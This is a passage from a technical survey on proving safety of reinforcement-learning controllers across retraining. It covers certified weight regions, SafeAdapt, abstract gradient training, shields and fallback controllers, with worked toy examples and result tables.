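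In the disagreement experiments described earlier, Amir, Maayan and colleagues bounded the differences between controllers trained with different seeds. They used the bounds to select controllers, not to transfer proofs. For Cartpole, they needed 400 queries per pair of controllers, whereas checking a known property directly takes one query per controller. Bounding the difference first makes sense only if it is much easier than verifying the second controller, or if the same bound can be used to prove many properties.

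Recent research on differences has partly shifted to comparing two runs of the same network. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run one network on two slightly different inputs and prove that its outputs stay close. Their tool, SABRE, splits cases according to which run gives a neuron the higher value. Of 817 problems, it solved more than tools that split on each run's neurons separately did. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends the approach of Teuber and colleagues to the same kind of comparison. Both methods rely on the two runs having identical weights, so the results do not show that they would work on networks trained from different seeds.

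For single-step properties of small controllers, reusing a proof saves little time because a new proof is quick. Reuse would save much more in closed-loop verification, but the methods described here check a network's outputs for a set of inputs and do not follow trajectories.

### Proofs through a distilled decision tree

Another approach is to verify a simpler model that imitates the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, apply this approach to simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for three targets. They train a decision tree to copy each drone's neural network, translate the trees into a probabilistic model, and check 18 properties of that model with the model checker PRISM. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test cases.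 The model satisfied 16 of the 18 properties, including all five safety properties. Its collision probability was 0.3%, below the 1% limit.

These results apply to the trees. To extend them to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal give a bound based on how often the two disagree. If the disagreement rate is ε per step and an episode has H steps, the chance of any disagreement in an episode is at most H × ε. Without a disagreement, the tree and the network behave identically. The network's collision probability is therefore at most

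p + H × ε,

where p is the tree's collision probability. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the second term alone is 4.2, and since no probability can exceed 1, the bound gives no information. To prove that the network stays below the 1% limit, ε would have to be at most 0.000035, which means agreement on about 99.9965% of steps.

The measured gaps were much smaller. Farooq and Iqbal ran the networks for 10,000 simulated episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the trees' 0.3%. On the three safety properties they compared, the trees and networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The largest gap, 4.4 points, was in the probability of capturing all three targets, which was 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding, which helps explain why the safety figures were so similar.

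The simulations are good evidence that drones controlled by these networks rarely collide, but they are tests rather than proofs, and their estimate of the collision rate does not depend on the tree model. The tree model also contains approximations, such as neighbouring drones' behaviour estimated from recorded episodes, and Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that its probabilities are guaranteed upper limits.

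In principle, one verified tree could be used for many retrained networks, if each were compared with the tree separately. At 97.9% agreement, the bound would be just as uninformative for each network. If two networks are compared with the tree on the same set of states and each disagrees with it on 2.1% of them, the networks can disagree with each other on up to 4.2%, which may include the few states where a wrong action causes a collision.

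## Proving safety for a whole region of network weights

An ordinary verifier lets the input vary and treats the weights as constants. If it also lets the weights vary, one proof can cover every network in a *certified weight region*. A team can then check a retrained controller just by comparing its weights with the region's limits.

### Weights as intervals

The simplest region is a box, which gives every weight its own lower and upper limit. Bound propagation works almost as it does for fixed weights. If a neuron's output lies between l and u, and the weight on an outgoing connection lies between v and w, their product lies between the smallest and the largest of lv, lw, uv and uw. Adding these ranges gives a range for each neuron in the next layer. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the network's output.

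Network A from the earlier toy example computes f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.25) + c · ReLU(0.1 − x) − 0.01 with c = 0. It satisfies the property "never move forward for x in [0, 0.2]" because its output is never above 0 there. Seven numbers define it: an incoming weight, an offset and an outgoing weight for each of two hidden units, and the final offset of −0.01. Suppose each number can change by up to α in either direction. For x between 0 and 0.2:

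- The first unit's input is at most 0.2(1 + α) − 0.25 + α = 1.2α − 0.05. This is negative for α up to 0.04, so the unit outputs zero and its outgoing weight has no effect.
- The second unit outputs at most 0.1 + α. Its outgoing weight c is at most α, so it adds at most α(0.1 + α).
- The final offset is at most −0.01 + α.

The output is therefore at most 1.1α + α² − 0.01. This bound is negative for α up to about 0.009, so the calculation proves the property for infinitely many networks.

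A larger box of this shape would contain unsafe networks, because some network in the box reaches the bound exactly at x = 0. If only c changes, it can rise to 0.1 before the property fails. In the box, all seven numbers can change at once, and a rise of 0.01 in the final offset would use up the whole margin.

Network B, with c = 1, lies far outside the box. The copy of A with its hidden units swapped does too, because its first incoming weight is −1 instead of 1, but by permutation symmetry it behaves exactly like A. A network outside the box may therefore be safe.

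*Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) gives general algorithms for bounding the outputs of networks whose inputs, weights and offsets all lie in intervals. It compares two methods. The method that often does better when only the inputs vary was slower and less precise than the other, and used more memory, once the weights varied too. A good method for ordinary verification may therefore not be good for weight regions.

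Interval bounds can also fail to prove safety when every network in the box is safe. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves a similar result for ordinary networks with fixed weights. Robust ReLU networks exist for a certain one-dimensional dataset of three points, but interval analysis cannot fully prove the robustness of any of them.

### Searching for the largest box

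The intervals do not all need the same width. Since network A's first unit outputs zero throughout [0, 0.2], its outgoing weight can take any value. The property also holds for every network in this box:

| Number | Value in A | Certified range |
|---|---|---|
| First unit, incoming weight | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| First unit, offset | −0.25 | −0.28 to −0.22 |
| First unit, outgoing weight | 1 | any |
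| Second unit, incoming weight | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Second unit, offset | 0.1 | 0.075 to 0.125 |
| Second unit, outgoing weight (c) | 0 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| Final offset | −0.01 | −0.015 to −0.005 |

Every interval except the last is wider than before. But some of these networks are useless, because the robot never moves if the first unit's outgoing weight is negative.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed a way to search for large regions automatically. They define a *locally invariant domain* as a connected set T of weight vectors that contains the current weights and in which every θ′ satisfies

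E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

φ measures the network's error on an input x with correct answer y, for example 0 if the network is right and 1 if it is wrong. E is the average over the data distribution, and δ is the highest average error the team will accept. A larger domain leaves more room for later training, so the team looks for the largest one.

Searching over all possible shapes is intractable, so they restrict T to simple ones such as boxes and bound the score by interval propagation. This takes at most four times as long as running the network normally. The bound is also differentiable, which means that gradient methods can adjust the limits of the box. The search works with the expression

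size of T + λ(δ − bound on the average score in T),

where λ is a penalty rate that is never negative. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first raises λ if the bound exceeds δ, or lowers it if there is room to spare, and then uses the new λ to adjust the limits of the box so that the expression increases. This is a *primal-dual* method. It can end slightly over the limit, so a separate calculation certifies the final box.

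The team can then train on new data with any algorithm, as long as it *projects* the weights back into the domain after each update. For a box, this means clipping any weight that has left its interval to the nearest limit. If the network has to retain several earlier tasks, the team computes a domain for each and keeps the weights in their intersection.

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one test, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but boxes from early in the search left the network better able to learn the next task. The search can increase the box's volume by widening intervals for weights that hardly affect the output, like the unrestricted weight in network A, while nearly freezing weights needed for the next task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes during the search and choose among them. In deep networks, the early layers tend to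 be almost frozen because uncertainty there widens the bounds in every later layer.

The guarantee concerns an average over data, which the team has to estimate from a sample. If φ lies between 0 and 1 and the sample contains N independent examples, the bound on the sample average has to be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

to establish the limit with confidence 1 − β. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the deduction is 1.5 percentage points. To certify an error rate of at most 5%, for example, the bound on the sample would have to be 3.5% or lower. The examples used for this check must not have influenced the choice of box, or the estimate will be too favourable.

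A limit on the average failure rate is a weak safety guarantee. A controller that fails in 1% of states meets a 1% limit even if those are all the states with an obstacle straight ahead. Retraining can also change which states a robot visits, so an average over the old states may be a poor guide to how the new controller performs in use.

### SafeAdapt

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) replace the average with a condition on every state where the controller could make a dangerous choice. They take a controller that is safe on one task and train it on a second, guaranteeing that it remains safe on the first.

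Engineers first supply a rule that labels unsafe actions. An action is unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state, such as a hole in the ice. A state with at least one unsafe action is called *safety-critical*. The method then lists every safety-critical state and the safe actions in it. The method needs no other information about how the environment behaves.

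In each of these states, the method adds up the probabilities that the controller gives to the safe actions. If there are k safe actions, the total has to exceed k/(k + 1). Their average probability is then above 1/(k + 1), so at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(k + 1). The unsafe actions have a combined probability below 1/(k + 1), so each unsafe action is also below it. The most probable action is therefore safe.

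For example, when the warehouse robot has an obstacle straight ahead, left and right are safe and forward is not. With k = 2, the threshold is 2/3. If left and right together have a probability above 2/3, at least one of them has more than 1/3 and forward has less than 1/3.

A total at or below the threshold can be inconclusive. Anisimov and colleagues give two examples that fit this robot:

| Left | Right | Forward | Safe total | Action chosen |
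|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | left (safe) |
| 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | forward (unsafe) |

The second controller has the higher total but makes the unsafe choice. The method uses the total anyway because it changes smoothly with the weights, which a gradient search requires. A low enough total does prove that the controller is unsafe. In this example, any total below 1/2 is low enough, because forward then has more than half the probability.

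The primal-dual search next finds a large box around the controller's weights. Interval propagation computes a lower bound on the safe total in each safety-critical state, and this bound holds for every network in the box. States can have different numbers of safe actions, so the method applies the strictest threshold to every state.

Finally, the controller trains on the second task with PPO, and the program clips every weight to its interval after each update. Every intermediate network is therefore safe on the first task, as long as it always takes its most probable action. PPO explores by choosing actions at random, so the guarantee does not cover exploration during training.

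The check covers one decision at a time, but it gives a closed-loop guarantee. If every state has a safe action and the controller always chooses one, the system can never move from a safe state to an unsafe one.

The researchers tested the method with ten seeds on two grid games. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes, and the second task has the holes in different places. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the second task moves the apples. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first task but sets no hard limits. The table gives averages after training on the second task:

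| Game | Method | Safe choices in critical states, first task | Safe episodes, first task | Reward, first task | Reward, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
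| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt preserved safety in every run, and on these small games it did so without losing reward on the second task. However, its Poisoned Apple controllers ended up earning less than half of the 1.96 reward that the original controllers had earned on the first task. On a larger, eight-by-eight Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt still made only safe choices on the first task, but it solved the second in 88% of runs, while the other two methods solved it in every run.

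Anisimov and colleagues trained a separate original controller for each of the ten seeds and certified a box around it. Their results therefore show that the procedure works repeatedly, but not that one box covers controllers from all ten seeds. They also gave each original controller extra training on the safe actions before certifying it, because the method cannot build a box around a controller that misses the threshold.

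The proof requires a finite list of states and actions, with at least one safe action in every safety-critical state. A robot with continuous laser readings would need a different version, perhaps with intervals for the inputs as well as the weights, as in the calculation for network A. The guarantee also covers only the first task, so in Frozen Lake it does not prove that the retrained controller avoids the new holes.

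### Controllers with random weights

A *Bayesian neural network* stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) studies controllers of this kind, which draw new weights for every decision. The distributions are usually normal, so they give some probability to arbitrarily extreme values, and the controller nearly always has some chance of drawing unsafe weights.

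They solve this by certifying a box that extends ε on either side of each weight's mean, and making the controller reject any sampled weights outside it. For a single decision, they write a system of constraints that has a solution exactly when some network in the box is unsafe. Unlike interval propagation, this loses no precision, but solving the constraints takes more computation.

To prove closed-loop safety, the method searches for an *invariant*, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. From any state in the set, every network in the box must lead to a state that is also in the set. The system can then never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs, even if the weights change within the box from one decision to the next.

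A second neural network learns to represent the invariant by classifying states as inside or outside. A constraint solver checks the three conditions, and whenever it finds a counterexample, the second network trains on it and the solver tries again. The researchers increase ε step by step until a proof fails or time runs out. The table gives the largest ε they could prove, as a multiple of the standard deviation σ of the weights:

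| Task | First layer fixed, later layers random | All layers random |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising an unstable linear system | 2σ | 0.5σ |
| Balancing a pendulum | 2σ | 1.5σ |
| Avoiding an approaching intruder | 2σ | 1.5σ |

These proofs took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. Unlike SafeAdapt, they allow continuous states but require a piecewise-linear model of the environment.

Even the wider boxes contain only a small part of the distribution. An interval of 2σ on either side of the mean holds about 95% of a normal distribution, so 100 independent random weights all fall inside their intervals in only about 1% of draws. The controller can avoid this problem by redrawing each weight separately. But the distribution describes uncertainty around one trained solution, and independent training runs may produce weights that are much further apart.

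Lechner and colleagues also proposed using the box for safe exploration. The controller would try different weights from inside the box, and the program would project the means back into it after each update. Their guarantee would cover the trial runs themselves, which SafeAdapt's does not.

### Bounding everything that training can produce

Instead of building a box around a finished network, a verifier can follow training itself and enclose all the weights it could produce. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, do this to limit the damage from an attacker who tampers with training data. Their method, *abstract gradient training*, begins with an interval of zero width at each initial weight. At every training step, it bounds the gradient over all the permitted changes to the data and all the weights that earlier steps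 could have produced. With learning rate η, it then updates the limits of each interval:

new lower limit = old lower limit − η × largest possible gradient,

new upper limit = old upper limit − η × smallest possible gradient.

The final box contains the weights that training would produce from any permitted version of the data. A verifier can then check a property for the whole box.

This method allows the data to vary. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends it to removing or replacing examples, but assumes that the initial weights, data order and training settings are fixed. According to the paper, these assumptions can be relaxed, but doing so would require more computation and give looser bounds.

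Work from autumn 2026 keeps the same restriction. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (2026) uses such boxes to bound how much any small group of training examples can affect a model's output, starting from fixed initial weights. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) goes further and encloses the results of training on every possible dataset of a given size, to bound the expected gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. It still fixes all the random choices in training, and its bounds become looser as networks get deeper and training gets longer.

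Starting with a wide interval for each weight tends to fail as a way to cover random initialisation. A simple case shows why. Suppose training adjusts a single weight w to minimise ½(w − 1)², with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is w − 1, so each step shrinks the distance between w and 1 by 10%. If the initial weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1, all possible results after 50 steps lie within a range about 0.01 wide.

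The interval method gives a range about 235 wide. It combines the smallest weight with the largest gradient, even though the largest gradient occurs only at the largest weight. As a result, the range grows by 10% per step instead of shrinking. Shapes more complex than boxes can represent such dependencies between weights and gradients, but the most precise ones require solving an NP-hard problem at each step.

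Permutation symmetry is another obstacle. A training recipe that can produce network A can normally also produce a copy with its units swapped, because random initialisation treats the units alike. The smallest box that contains both networks allows each unit an incoming weight from −1 to 1, an offset from −0.25 to 0.1 and an outgoing weight from 0 to 1. That box also contains network B, which is unsafe. So no proof based on a single box could cover both A and its copy, even if both were safe and we knew exactly which weights training could produce.

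In most reinforcement learning, the data also depend on the weights, so the method would have to bound both. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty by training on stored data. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound on expected reward after an attacker changes a limited amount of the data. The expectation averages over the randomness of training, including the seed, so some seeds could still produce poor or unsafe controllers if others perform well enough to keep the average above the bound.

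### Covering more than one seed

A certified box covers small changes to a verified model, and an independently trained network usually lies outside it. In the toy example, suppose c varies uniformly between −1 and 1 across seeds and everything else stays the same. Then 55% of networks satisfy the property, but the first box, with α = 0.009, covers 0.9% of all networks, and the wider one in the table covers 4%. For a box to cover a real network, hundreds or thousands of weights would all have to fall within their limits.

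Aligning the hidden units before the comparison removes mismatches caused only by their order. For example, swapping the units of the swapped copy back gives A, which is inside the box. The alignment method doesn't have to be proved correct, because any order that puts the network inside the box is enough. A proof for one box therefore also covers every reordered version of it, about 10⁸⁹ boxes for a layer of 64 units. But alignment helps only if the two training runs have learnt nearly the same units. A network with c = −0.5 is safe and has its units in the same order as A, but it is outside both boxes.

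A more dependable approach is to start every run from the same verified model and clip its weights to the certified box, as SafeAdapt does. One proof then shows that every controller this restricted procedure can produce satisfies the safety property, even though the seed changes the exploration, the minibatches and the environment's random events. The initial weights can also vary with the seed, as long as they are drawn from the box.

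Keeping controllers inside the box reduces their variety and sometimes their performance. They all stay close to one parent, so they may share any fault that the certified property does not cover. The best controller for a new task may also lie outside the box, as the results on the larger Frozen Lake suggest. If the team changes the network's architecture, the box no longer applies.

Training can also aim for a wider box by rewarding a larger margin. If network A's final offset were −0.06 instead of −0.01, each number could change by about 0.047 instead of 0.009. But the robot would be more cautious. From a distance of 1, it would stop 0.3 from the obstacle instead of 0.2.

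For some properties, a designer can remove the limits on the weights altogether by building the property into the network. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves this for a type of layer used to model RNA interference, a process that controls gene activity. Whatever the data or training algorithm, the layer satisfies a monotonicity property at every step of training, because the proof uses only the layer's form and basic conditions that all its permitted parameters meet. The toy robot's property allows a similar construction. If the controller computes

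f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.2) · g(x) − 0.01,

where g is any neural network, its output is −0.01 at every distance up to 0.2. The robot therefore stays put there whatever weights training gives to g, and so for every seed. This is easy with one input and a simple forbidden range, but few safety requirements for real robots are simple enough to write into the network's formula.

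## Guarantees that do not depend on the network

When a requirement is too complicated to build into a network's formula, engineers can enforce it outside the network by checking each proposed action before the robot carries it out. The proof is then about the actions that pass this check, so it holds no matter which network proposes them.

### How a shield works

A *shield* is a component outside the network that replaces unsafe actions at run time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute one from a temporal-logic requirement, such as "always stay out of the stairwell", and a simplified model of the environment. For each state and action, the model must list every state that could really come next, but it can leave out rewards, probabilities and anything else that doesn't affect the requirement.

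The computation treats control as a game in which the environment always picks the worst possible outcome. It starts with the set W of all states that meet the requirement, removes from W every state in which every action could lead outside W, and repeats until no more states drop out. The remaining states form the *winning region*. In each of them, the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in W.

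Repeating the removal lets the shield block actions that would make a later failure unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the algorithm removes every state in which braking would come too late.

The system starts in W. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to a state in W, so the system never leaves W and never violates the requirement. This safety proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it covers every controller a training recipe can produce, as well as other architectures and random exploration during training.

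A *pre-shield* gives the controller a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the controller choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe, so it also works with a network that was trained without it.

Requirements can also involve the past. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. Up to two litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The game has 602 states because it tracks recent valve changes as well as the water level. The resulting shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add six litres.

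### Two controllers behind one shield

Suppose the warehouse robot moves on a three-by-three grid from A1 to C3. C2 is an open stairwell, which it must never enter. B2 has a wet floor, where the robot may slide east whichever way it tries to move. Moving into a wall leaves the robot where it is.

The algorithm starts with the eight cells other than C2. It removes B2, because any move from there could end in the stairwell. Each of the other seven cells has a move that is certain to stay among the seven, so the algorithm stops. The shield allows these moves:

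| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start: any move | any except south | any except south |
| 2 | any except east | wet floor, outside W | stairwell |
| 3 | any move | any except north | goal: any except north |

Two training runs produce controllers that choose different actions in A2. The first goes south and reaches C3 through A3 and B3, and the shield never intervenes. The second selects east, across the wet floor, a route that is just as short if the robot doesn't slip. Without a shield, this robot would sometimes fall down the stairs.

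Suppose a post-shield replaces the second robot's blocked action in A2 with the controller's next-ranked action. If that action is south, the robot follows the first robot's route. If it is north, the robot moves back and forth between A1 and A2 forever. It stays out of the stairwell but never reaches its destination, because the shield guarantees only the requirement it was built for. The same shield would work for a controller from a third training run without any new calculation.

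### Shields that allow some risk

In some environments no useful action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that computes shields for environments with known probabilities. It calculates the *risk* of each action in each state once, before training starts. The risk is the probability of eventually violating the requirement if the controller takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action meets that threshold, it allows the least risky ones.

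The experiments used a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, with five training runs per setting. Agents with a shield (δ = 0.01 or 0.001) earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Agents without one also reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

A positive threshold weakens the guarantee, because it limits the risk of each decision but not the risk of a whole run. Suppose one action drops the robot into lava with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves it where it was, while another action takes it to permanent safety. The first action has a risk of 0.01, so a shield with δ = 0.01 allows it every time. If the controller kept choosing that action, the robot would have a 63% chance of falling into the lava within 100 steps.

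*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield design can avoid this kind of trade-off in general. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of the environment that leaves the controller's choices open. If the permitted probability of failure is zero, a shield can make every controller safe without interfering with those that are already safe. For any limit strictly between zero and one, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can do both.

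### Permissive policies and the worst case

One way to get a guarantee for whole runs is to check all the allowed choices together. A shield's list of allowed moves is a permissive policy τ, which gives each state s a set of allowed actions τ(s). If a model checker finds that the worst-case probability of failure under τ is p, then

for all θ such that f_θ always picks an action in τ(s), the probability of failure is at most p.

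In the lava example, the worst case is 1, so the check would expose the problem.

In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015), Dräger, Forejt and colleagues call such a policy *sound* for a property if every controller that follows it satisfies the property, whatever the environment does. In their example, a robot must reach its destination in at most five moves on average, even if a second robot gets in its way. Starting south takes 3.5 moves on average and starting east takes 5, provided the robot makes the right moves afterwards. A policy that allows both starts and prescribes those later moves is therefore sound. Their method searches for a sound policy that forbids as little as possible, which is an NP-hard problem.

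A permissive policy can also come from trained networks, as with the combined taxi policy described earlier. In *COOL-MC*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) build one from a single network for a taxi with an imprecise fuel gauge. They allow every action the network would choose at any fuel level consistent with the reading, then compute the best and worst cases.

Leaving the choice of actions open makes the model larger. In one of Gross and Spieker's collision-avoidance tasks, the full MDP had about 119 million transitions, and the model checker ran out of memory. With one trained network choosing the actions, the model had 29 million transitions and the check succeeded. Gross and Spieker point out that checking the whole environment gives bounds, not the trained controller's actual performance. A worst-case bound can be far above a particular controller's failure rate.

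### Verification-guided shielding

A shield has to run at every step, even though most of the controller's choices may be safe. Corsi and colleagues developed *verification-guided shielding*, which switches the shield off wherever a verifier has proved the network behaves safely.

They tested it on two navigation tasks. In the simpler one, Particle World, an agent with four distance sensors moves through a two-dimensional arena and must never take a step towards an obstacle that is longer than the distance to it. The five PPO agents mentioned earlier, the best of more than 250, were trained on this task. They succeeded in 91% to 97% of attempts and had a clean safety record in trials, but all five had counterexamples.

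It is unclear how many agents they verified. The text says that formal analysis of hundreds of trained models found none that was safe on all inputs, but the results table lists only these five. The documented finding is therefore that all five agents, which were selected for their success, had violations. This does not give a pass rate for the whole pool.

The method first splits the input space into small regions and samples points in each to estimate where the network is safe. The verifier Marabou then checks the regions that look safe, and the method marks any region with a counterexample as unsafe. In Particle World, this left about 60,000 unsafe regions per agent on average, too many to search quickly at every step, so the next stage merges them into fewer, larger ones. A merged region may include some safe inputs, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary. At run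 time, the program checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe region and activates the shield only if it does.

The table gives the results for Particle World. Runtimes are multiples of the time an episode takes without a shield:

| Seed | Actions replaced by full shield | Runtime, full shield | Steps with guided shield active | Runtime, guided shield | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
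| 12 | 9.6% | 40.0× | 28.6% | 14.1× | 1.4 h |
| 66 | 5.6% | 32.5× | 32.4% | 13.1× | 2.0 h |
| 239 | 5.3% | 36.3× | 44.5% | 21.5× | 2.2 h |
| 251 | 11.0% | 31.1× | 37.6% | 13.2× | 2.3 h |
| 258 | 10.9% | 35.5× | 33.8% | 13.9× | 2.2 h |

With the full shield, no agent collided. Without it, collision rates on the same measurement were 0.21% to 0.62%, low enough that 100 trials could show no collisions. The runtime multiples were large partly because the shield contained 1,000 logical formulas and the network had only two layers of 16 neurons.

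In the second task, where a robot navigates with laser readings, the full shield multiplied the runtime by 4.4 to 4.8 and the guided one by 1.5 to 3.6. But the researchers skipped formal verification for this task to save time, so the regions without a shield have only a probabilistic guarantee. The guarantee in Particle World may also have a gap. As in the Turtlebot study, the researchers typically counted a violation only if the wrong action scored highest by a set margin. If they did so when certifying the safe regions, the network could still output unsafe actions there while the shield is off.

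The safe regions are verified for only one set of weights. In the laser task, the guided shield was active for 1.3% of steps with one seed and 61.7% with another. The team has to find and verify the regions again after each retraining, because with the old regions the shield could be off in states where the new network is unsafe.

### Fallback controllers and barrier functions

Safe actions can also come from a simpler controller that the team has already verified. In the *Simplex architecture*, an unverified controller acts until a monitor predicts a loss of safety, and then the verified controller takes over as a backup. The team can retrain the unverified controller as often as it likes, provided the monitor always switches while the backup can still recover.

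For continuous movement, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, a function h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter changes each proposed action as little as possible so that

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it stays there whatever the network proposes. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.2 from an obstacle, so h is its distance minus 0.2, and γ is 0.5. At a distance of 0.4 it may advance by at most 0.1, so if the network proposes 0.3, the filter cuts the move to 0.1. The filter needs a model of how the robot moves, and the designer has to find an h that always leaves at least one permitted action.

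### A wrapper that guarantees reaching a goal

A fallback controller can also guarantee that a system reaches a goal region. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a trained network with a fallback controller that reliably gets there but may do so inefficiently. Its method, CALF-Wrapper, also uses the network's *critic*, an estimate of future reward learnt during training.

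The wrapper stores a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. Whenever the estimate for the current state exceeds the reference by at least a fixed amount ν, the network acts and the reference rises to the new estimate. Otherwise the fallback usually acts, but the network may still act, with a probability that shrinks over time. By default, the fallback always acts inside the goal region.

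The main theorem assumes that the critic's estimate has an upper limit and that the fallback approaches the goal from every starting state with probability at least 1 − ε. Under these assumptions, the fallback's guarantee also holds for the wrapped system. Each time the critic selects the network, the reference rises by at least ν, so the critic can select it only a limited number of times. For example, if the reference starts at −100, the limit is 0 and ν is 0.05, the critic can select the network at most 2,000 times. The probabilities of the random turns have a finite sum, so with probability 1 there are finitely many random turns too. After the last turn of either kind, only the fallback acts.

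The proof does not depend on how good the network is, so the result covers every seed. The team can meet the first assumption by capping the critic's output, but the second is demanding because the fallback has to recover from any state in which the network leaves the system. The theorem does not limit how long the system takes to reach the goal. A second theorem bounds the time to get close to it, under stronger assumptions.

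The researchers tested the wrapper in simulation on four tasks, using networks from early, middle and late stages of training quality and 100 trials per result. The table shows two of the tasks with the "Guarded" setting, which gives the network few random turns:

| Task and network | Goal reached, network alone | Goal reached, wrapped | Return, network alone | Return, wrapped | Return, fallback alone |
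|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak | 0% | 100% | −1,096 | −376 | −373 |
| Pendulum, strong | 77% | 100% | −341 | −203 | −373 |
| Underwater vehicle, weak | 5% | 100% | −5,824 | −1,889 | −660 |
| Underwater vehicle, strong | 100% | 100% | −539 | −498 | −660 |

The Guarded setting reached the goal in every trial on all four tasks. Combining the network with the fallback could earn more reward than either controller alone when the network was strong, but it earned much less than the fallback alone with the weak underwater network.

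When the weak pendulum network was allowed to choose the action at almost every step, the system reached the goal in only 2% of trials. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the episodes ended before the fallback had enough time to reach the goal. The wrapper took less than 0.3 milliseconds per step, including the network's own computation. It guarantees only that the system reaches its goal, and does nothing to prevent collisions on the way.

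### Weighing the costs

A shield's guarantee depends on its model of the environment. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues no longer applies once the environment does something the model excludes. In the grid example, a shield built by someone who didn't know about the wet floor would let any controller move the robot into B2. The sensors limit the guarantee too. An obstacle can stand between two laser beams, so in their second task Corsi and colleagues promise only that the robot meets the listed requirements, not that it never collides.

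Building the model takes effort and expertise. Pranger and Könighofer generate models automatically for their grid worlds, but in other environments users have to write them. The tool also represents every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces.

A shield can lower performance by blocking a good action that the model wrongly classifies as dangerous, or by substituting a safe action that makes no progress on the task. It can also improve performance, as in the lava experiment, where agents no longer had to learn from falling in.

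The controller behind the shield may also get worse without anyone noticing. When a post-shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm can penalise the original action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case, training does not discourage the controller from proposing unsafe actions. Even penalties do not guarantee that it will stop proposing them, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

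With the shield, the underwater vehicle had a 100% success rate with both networks, although the weak network reached the goal in 5% of trials on its own. A team that looked only at the shielded success rate would miss this difference, which would matter if the shield later failed. Recording how often the shield intervenes after each retraining would give some warning. In Particle World, this rate varied by a factor of two between agents with similar success rates.

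The main reason to accept these drawbacks is that the team has to verify a shield only once. The proof still holds after retraining, even if the new controller has a different architecture. In Particle World, computing the shield took 2.69 seconds, while verifying the safe regions for the guided version took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours for each agent. The guided version runs faster but needs a separate proof for every seed. A team that retrains often would therefore do better with the full shield, if the robot's computer can run it in time. The team would need a new proof only when the requirement changes or the model no longer fits the robot or its surroundings.

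## Statistical guarantees about a training recipe

A team can measure how often its training recipe produces a safe controller even if it lacks the reliable model of the robot's surroundings needed to build a shield. Training with a random seed amounts to drawing one model at random from the family. The pass rate p is the probability that the verifier proves the property for that model. Finitely many training runs can support the claim that at least a certain share of the θ in Θ is safe, but not the stronger claim that every θ is.

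### Estimating the pass rate

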